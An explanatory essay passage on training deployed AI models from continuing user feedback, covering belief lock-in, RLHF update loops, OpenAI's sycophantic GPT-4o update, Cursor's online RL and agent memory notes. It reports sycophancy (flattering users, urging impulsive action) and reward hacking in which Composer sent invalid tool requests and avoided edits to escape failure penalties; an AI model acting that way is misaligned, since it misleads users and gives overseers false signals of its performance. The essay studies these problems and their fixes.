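Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this joint movement can entrench false beliefs. In their formal model, each person in a group keeps gathering noisy evidence about some quantity. An AI learns from everyone's beliefs and reports its own belief back to them. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier belief, so they count that belief twice. The AI then learns from their updated beliefs.

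Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. With N − 1 people, the group settles on a false value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and on the truth otherwise. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so the confidence that circulates through the AI eventually grows fourfold on every round trip. New evidence only adds a fixed amount each time and soon stops mattering, which leaves everyone with whatever errors their early evidence contained. At weights of 0.05 the product is 0.25, and the new evidence wins.

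Having millions of users doesn't guarantee that the condition is met because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. A Bayesian would avoid the problem by subtracting their own contribution from the AI's report before updating. Retraining on pooled text can't make that correction, because it is rarely clear from the text which opinions came from an AI.

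The researchers also ran a simulation in which a language model played both 100 people and an authority they repeatedly consulted on four contested topics. The authority knew only what the people believed. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about real people, because the instructions set how much the simulated people trusted the authority, and none of them received outside evidence.

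The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. If the feedback loop exists, variety should start to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches. But over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers compared each heavy user's messages over time, variety appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, but only two effects were statistically significant.

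Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and acknowledge that they haven't ruled out other causes. For example, users may make different requests of a new version because it is better at different things. A narrower range of topics also doesn't mean that anyone's beliefs have become false. The researchers propose randomised trials, which chatbot developers could run by giving different versions to similar groups of users.

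## What has happened when deployed models were updated from continuing feedback?

Developers already train assistants on people's reactions to released versions. They collect judgements of the current assistant's answers, fit a reward model to them, train the assistant towards higher scores, test the result and release it. People then judge the new assistant's answers, and those judgements are used for the next update. Each round therefore covers only answers that the last update made likely, and if an update eliminates some kind of answer, people no longer get to judge answers of that kind.

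A developer could in principle update a language model after every judgement, but each update takes a lot of compute. The method in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) therefore gathers a large batch of comparisons before each update. In the cases below, the interval between updates ranges from under two hours to months.

### Weekly updates from paid raters

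*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this loop at Anthropic. The researchers updated their reward models and assistants about once a week because a reward model is least reliable on very good answers, which are rare in its training data, and an assistant trained to score highly produces mostly such answers.

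In each round, paid raters compared answers from the best assistants so far. The researchers mixed these comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and a new assistant on all of them. This was periodic retraining of the post-training stage only, because they did not continue training the previous assistant. Reinforcement learning makes an assistant's answers less varied, which would have made the new comparisons less varied too. To limit this, the researchers had raters talk to several versions of the assistant at once.

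In a controlled experiment, one assistant learned from about 44,000 of the original comparisons. Another learned from the same number, but two thirds of them involved better answers, including some from the updated assistants. Raters clearly preferred the second assistant. The experiment covered only helpfulness, but it is good evidence that judgements of a model's current answers improve it more than the same number of judgements of older, weaker answers.

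Raters' judgements also became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of the original comparisons, but only 67% of the comparisons between the updated assistants' answers.

More rounds of feedback could not fix a mistake in what Bai and colleagues asked raters to do. In conversations about harmful requests, raters picked the *more* harmful answer, to help find the assistant's weaknesses. The assistant could learn from the resulting data what to avoid, but little about how to refuse thoughtfully. Some early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more requests for ordinary help, and planned to ask raters for the best answer in future.

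### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used feedback from ordinary users to train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and this feedback led to the model becoming *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

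OpenAI trains its assistants on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

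The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows how that can happen. Suppose the old model is equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one, the candid answer's reward is higher by 0.10, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.02. At the optimum, the model gives the candid answer 99% of the time. Now suppose the developer is considering three changes, each of which shifts the reward difference by 0.04 towards flattery. With any one change, the candid answer still appears 95% of the time, so each change could easily pass a test on its own. With all three, the flattering answer has the higher reward, and the candid one appears only 27% of the time.

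OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive.

That response was weaker support than it seemed, because the trial with users was hardly independent of the training. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, and the new reward signal came from the same rating buttons. If people tend to reward flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it.

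Collecting more ratings would not have removed the bias either. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Averaging ratings from that many users leaves very little random error, but it doesn't remove a preference for agreeable answers that the users share. The statement also concedes that a single default personality can't suit everyone. A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI as admitting that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user whom ChatGPT has just encouraged to quit a job may well click thumbs-up, and by the time the advice turns out badly, the rating is already in the training data.

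To correct the model, OpenAI first changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation. This took effect quickly and reduced much of the harm. Restoring the previous weights took about another 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions even when a model's metrics look good. It also planned trials in which volunteers give direct feedback. These measures mostly add checks outside the rating system, which makes sense when the ratings are biased.

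### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, updates some of its models much more often. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training Tab on these responses. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

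In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing suggestions that users are at least 25% likely to accept. Feedback taught the model which suggestions users were likely to accept, but by choosing that threshold, Cursor had already decided how many unwanted interruptions a useful suggestion was worth.

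The updated Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

Cursor has to work quickly because its training method requires programmers' responses to the *current* model's suggestions. The method estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the average reward, and that estimate is correct only if the suggestions came from the model being changed. After an update, the old responses are no longer valid for this estimate. A Bayesian learning what programmers accept could keep using them, because a programmer's rejection of an edit yesterday is still evidence about that edit today. Cursor's loop retains past evidence only through its effect on the weights.

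In March 2026, Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, they turn billions of tokens of use into rewards, update all the weights, and test the new version before release. In trials against the earlier version, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. These are a company's figures for its own product, without margins of error, but the outcomes reflect what users want more closely than a click on a button does.

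The rewards still had loopholes. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool request. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks that it would probably fail. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a task has a 30% chance of success, a valid attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded one scores 0. Cursor closed the loophole by counting invalid requests as failures.

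Discarding the examples was a problem because invalid requests did not occur at random. The model's behaviour determined which failures were counted, much as the child in the career example chose which parent to ask.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

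Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely than simulated tests to catch such tricks, because people trying to finish their work notice when it isn't done. That is plausible for code that fails to run, but less reassuring for an assistant that gives personal advice, because the users most easily swayed by flattery are also the least likely to complain.

Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, with written hints, which are more informative than a score. A single error among hundreds of tool requests hardly changes the final reward, so Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model to give, without the hint, probabilities closer to those it gave with the hint. This is close to the self-distillation described earlier, in which a model learns to answer as if it had just read a passage. Cursor used the method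 in a training run, for coding style and communication as well as for tools. Unlike a thumbs-down, a similar hint could give the reason for a correction.

### When new feedback contradicts old

Developers who run these loops have to decide how much influence earlier feedback keeps. Bai's group retrained on all of it, while Cursor's method needs fresh responses at every step. Replay, weight penalties and separate modules can be applied to preferences as well as knowledge. Chen and colleagues note that replay raises privacy concerns, which are serious here because the old data may be private conversations that a company can't keep.

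Suppose last year's raters preferred a candid answer to a gentle one 70% of the time when the news was bad, and this year's users prefer it only 30% of the time. If a quarter of the new training data is replayed from last year, the candid answer is preferred in 40% of the comparisons. If three quarters is replayed, it is preferred in 60%. A developer might choose the share of replayed data only to limit forgetting, but that share would also determine which answer the assistant learns to give.

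A stronger penalty on changing the weights favours the older preference in the same way. Separate modules can preserve both preferences, but the system then needs a way to select between them in each conversation.

The right choice depends on why the feedback changed. If people's values have changed, the new data should count for more. If last year's raters were experts and this year's users are not, both groups may be right about what they want for themselves. Users may also have come to prefer gentle answers because the assistant kept giving them, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. The comparisons could look identical in all these cases, so a method for preventing forgetting can't determine which preference should be kept.

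Some apparent contradictions disappear when a model can tell situations apart. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. People generally want a full answer to a cooking question and a refusal to a request for a weapon, so a rule learned from one set of data can rank answers the wrong way round on the other. Training on both sets helped, and larger models did better. When the researchers weighted harmlessness ten times as heavily, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million weights but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. This result may not extend to cases where people disagree about the same request.

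### Keeping track of uncertainty

A developer can also reduce the damage from a bad update by recording how much evidence supports each preference, since an ordinary reward model's scores don't show whether they rest on ten judgements or ten thousand. A Bayesian reward model keeps a posterior over possible scoring rules. An ensemble of several reward models approximates this with less computation, using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble gives a familiar answer an average score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and an unusual answer 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.26. Training on the average would favour the unusual answer. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each, the familiar answer scores higher, at 0.58 to 0.44. Training then rewards the assistant less for answers whose scores rest on little evidence.

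This caution doesn't help with errors that all the reward models share. If users consistently reward flattery, every model in the ensemble will learn to score it highly, and their agreement will look like certainty. An ensemble trained on the same thumbs-up data would probably have made little difference to the GPT-4o update.

Knowing where the uncertainty is also helps a developer choose what to ask. In the running example, the assistant gives "brief" a probability of 0.22 after two picks, and one more ordinary pick is expected to reduce its uncertainty by 0.06 nats. Suppose the assistant could instead ask a direct question, and 95% of people who want brief answers would say yes, but only 5% of people who want full answers would. That question would be expected to reduce the uncertainty by 0.36 nats, about six times as much.

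The measured benefits come mostly from simpler problems, such as the 20 Questions games and the tests with small sets of labelled examples. Planning what to ask a deployed assistant's users is harder. A system can only choose questions that distinguish between hypotheses it already has, and the users who answer may want different things from those who don't. Asking too often can also bother users, and Cursor penalised unwanted suggestions for a similar reason.

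### Weights and memory at the end of 2026

Cursor's practice is still unusual. When its developers described Tab, they wrote that most other companies released a new model only every few months. According to The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*, Google researchers in late 2025 still regarded language models' inability to form long-term memories after training as a core problem.

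Elon Musk has claimed a faster schedule for Grok, the model from his company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He said Grok 4.20 would improve every week, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a blog post by a seller of Tesla accessories. But a weekly upgrade could change the model's instructions or tools without changing its weights, so this is weak evidence of continual training. SpaceXAI has since bought Cursor and, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. The company therefore owns both a working system for live updates and a leading model.

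Delaying new models makes each release safer, but companies that update weights only through new releases may then have to wait longer to correct a deployed model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models and postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he wanted more time to improve security.

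Developers have reasons to keep a deployed model's weights fixed. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an IBM software architect, says that people trust a model partly because it works the same way today as it did yesterday. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users, raising security and consistency problems. Its values could also change, and the developer's earlier tests would apply only to the old weights.

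In October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google published a continual-learning method with an offline "sleep" phase. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes how the model moves what it has recently learned into previously unused weights, then trains on examples it generates and filters itself. When it learned several languages in sequence, it forgot almost nothing. The other tests covered long documents, new facts and mathematics. None of the tests measured values, and training on self-generated examples could reinforce a model's existing leanings along with its knowledge.

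In the meantime, an assistant can store what it learns as text and reread it later. Anthropic introduced a feature called "dreaming" for this in May 2026. The Decoder reports that it reads an agent's stored notes and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new set of notes without duplicates or outdated entries, leaving the originals intact. Anthropic says dreaming can find recurring mistakes and "preferences shared across a team" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such notes can therefore carry values from one session to the next without training.

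Errors in a model's notes can also carry over into later sessions. In experiments that Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red* and kept notes between sessions. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes a run in which Claude noted that a building was on the far side of a mountain, when it was at the entrance. Each time Claude left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed the mountain. It fell from the same ledge three times before giving up and walking back to the previous town. In a step called dreaming, the model compared its notes with the full log of the session and corrected the entry. With the corrected notes, it got through the mountain in just under 2,000 steps.

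The correction worked because the log contained the answer. A log of conversations could also show that an assistant had misquoted a user, but it could not show whether the user's request for flattery reflected what they really valued, because it records only what was said.

Larger tests also suggest that such notes are useful. Over 128 idle periods, Claude built a reference wiki from 350,000 internal documents of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Accuracy on 25 hard questions rose from 13% to 48%, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*. A similar collection gave 87% accuracy on documents about company mergers, compared with 73% for ordinary search. But the process uses a lot of computation, and too many notes can overload later sessions.

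Gwern's *Guardian Angels*, a mid-2026 essay, argues that notes are too weak a form of learning. In Gwern's view, text in a prompt mainly helps a model find an answer it learned in training, so an hour spent correcting a model with fixed weights is largely wasted. The essay proposes fine-tuning a separate model for each person on that person's data as it arrives. The model would ask questions when unsure. Its values could still drift, but Gwern argues that the drift only has to be slow enough not to matter much within one lifetime.

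Gwern, who is founding a company to build models that are updated from continuing feedback, expects that an error will never return once it is corrected. This is optimistic, because fine-tuned models often fail to draw simple conclusions from new facts or forget old ones. Asking the user also doesn't protect against drift if the model has gradually changed the user, who would then approve of it.

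### Does memory change what an agent values?

Some alignment researchers think that learning after release could undo the alignment of future agents. Developers test a model before it has months of notes, and an agent could write conclusions in those notes that change its goals. Experiments on emergent misalignment give this worry some empirical support. Some of the models behaved badly only when a particular word appeared in the prompt, and memory adds a lot of untested text to the prompt. OpenAI also found that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect.

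Others reply that such an agent still has a language model at its core, so the methods that shape the model's behavior remain useful even if they don't cover everything the agent learns later. The *Pokémon* experiments support this reply. Over about 10,000 steps of the same game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 filled 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one badge. The newer Claude Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files, mostly strategies and lessons that it couldn't get from the screen, and won four badges. What the agent recorded depended heavily on the model's weights. A model trained to care about a user's interests would probably also take different notes from one trained to win approval, and use them differently.

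Developers can narrow the gap in testing by testing agents together with the memories they have built up. Dreaming leaves the old notes intact, so a developer could ask the same model the same questions about values, first with the old notes and then with the new ones, and restore the old notes if the answers were worse with the new ones.
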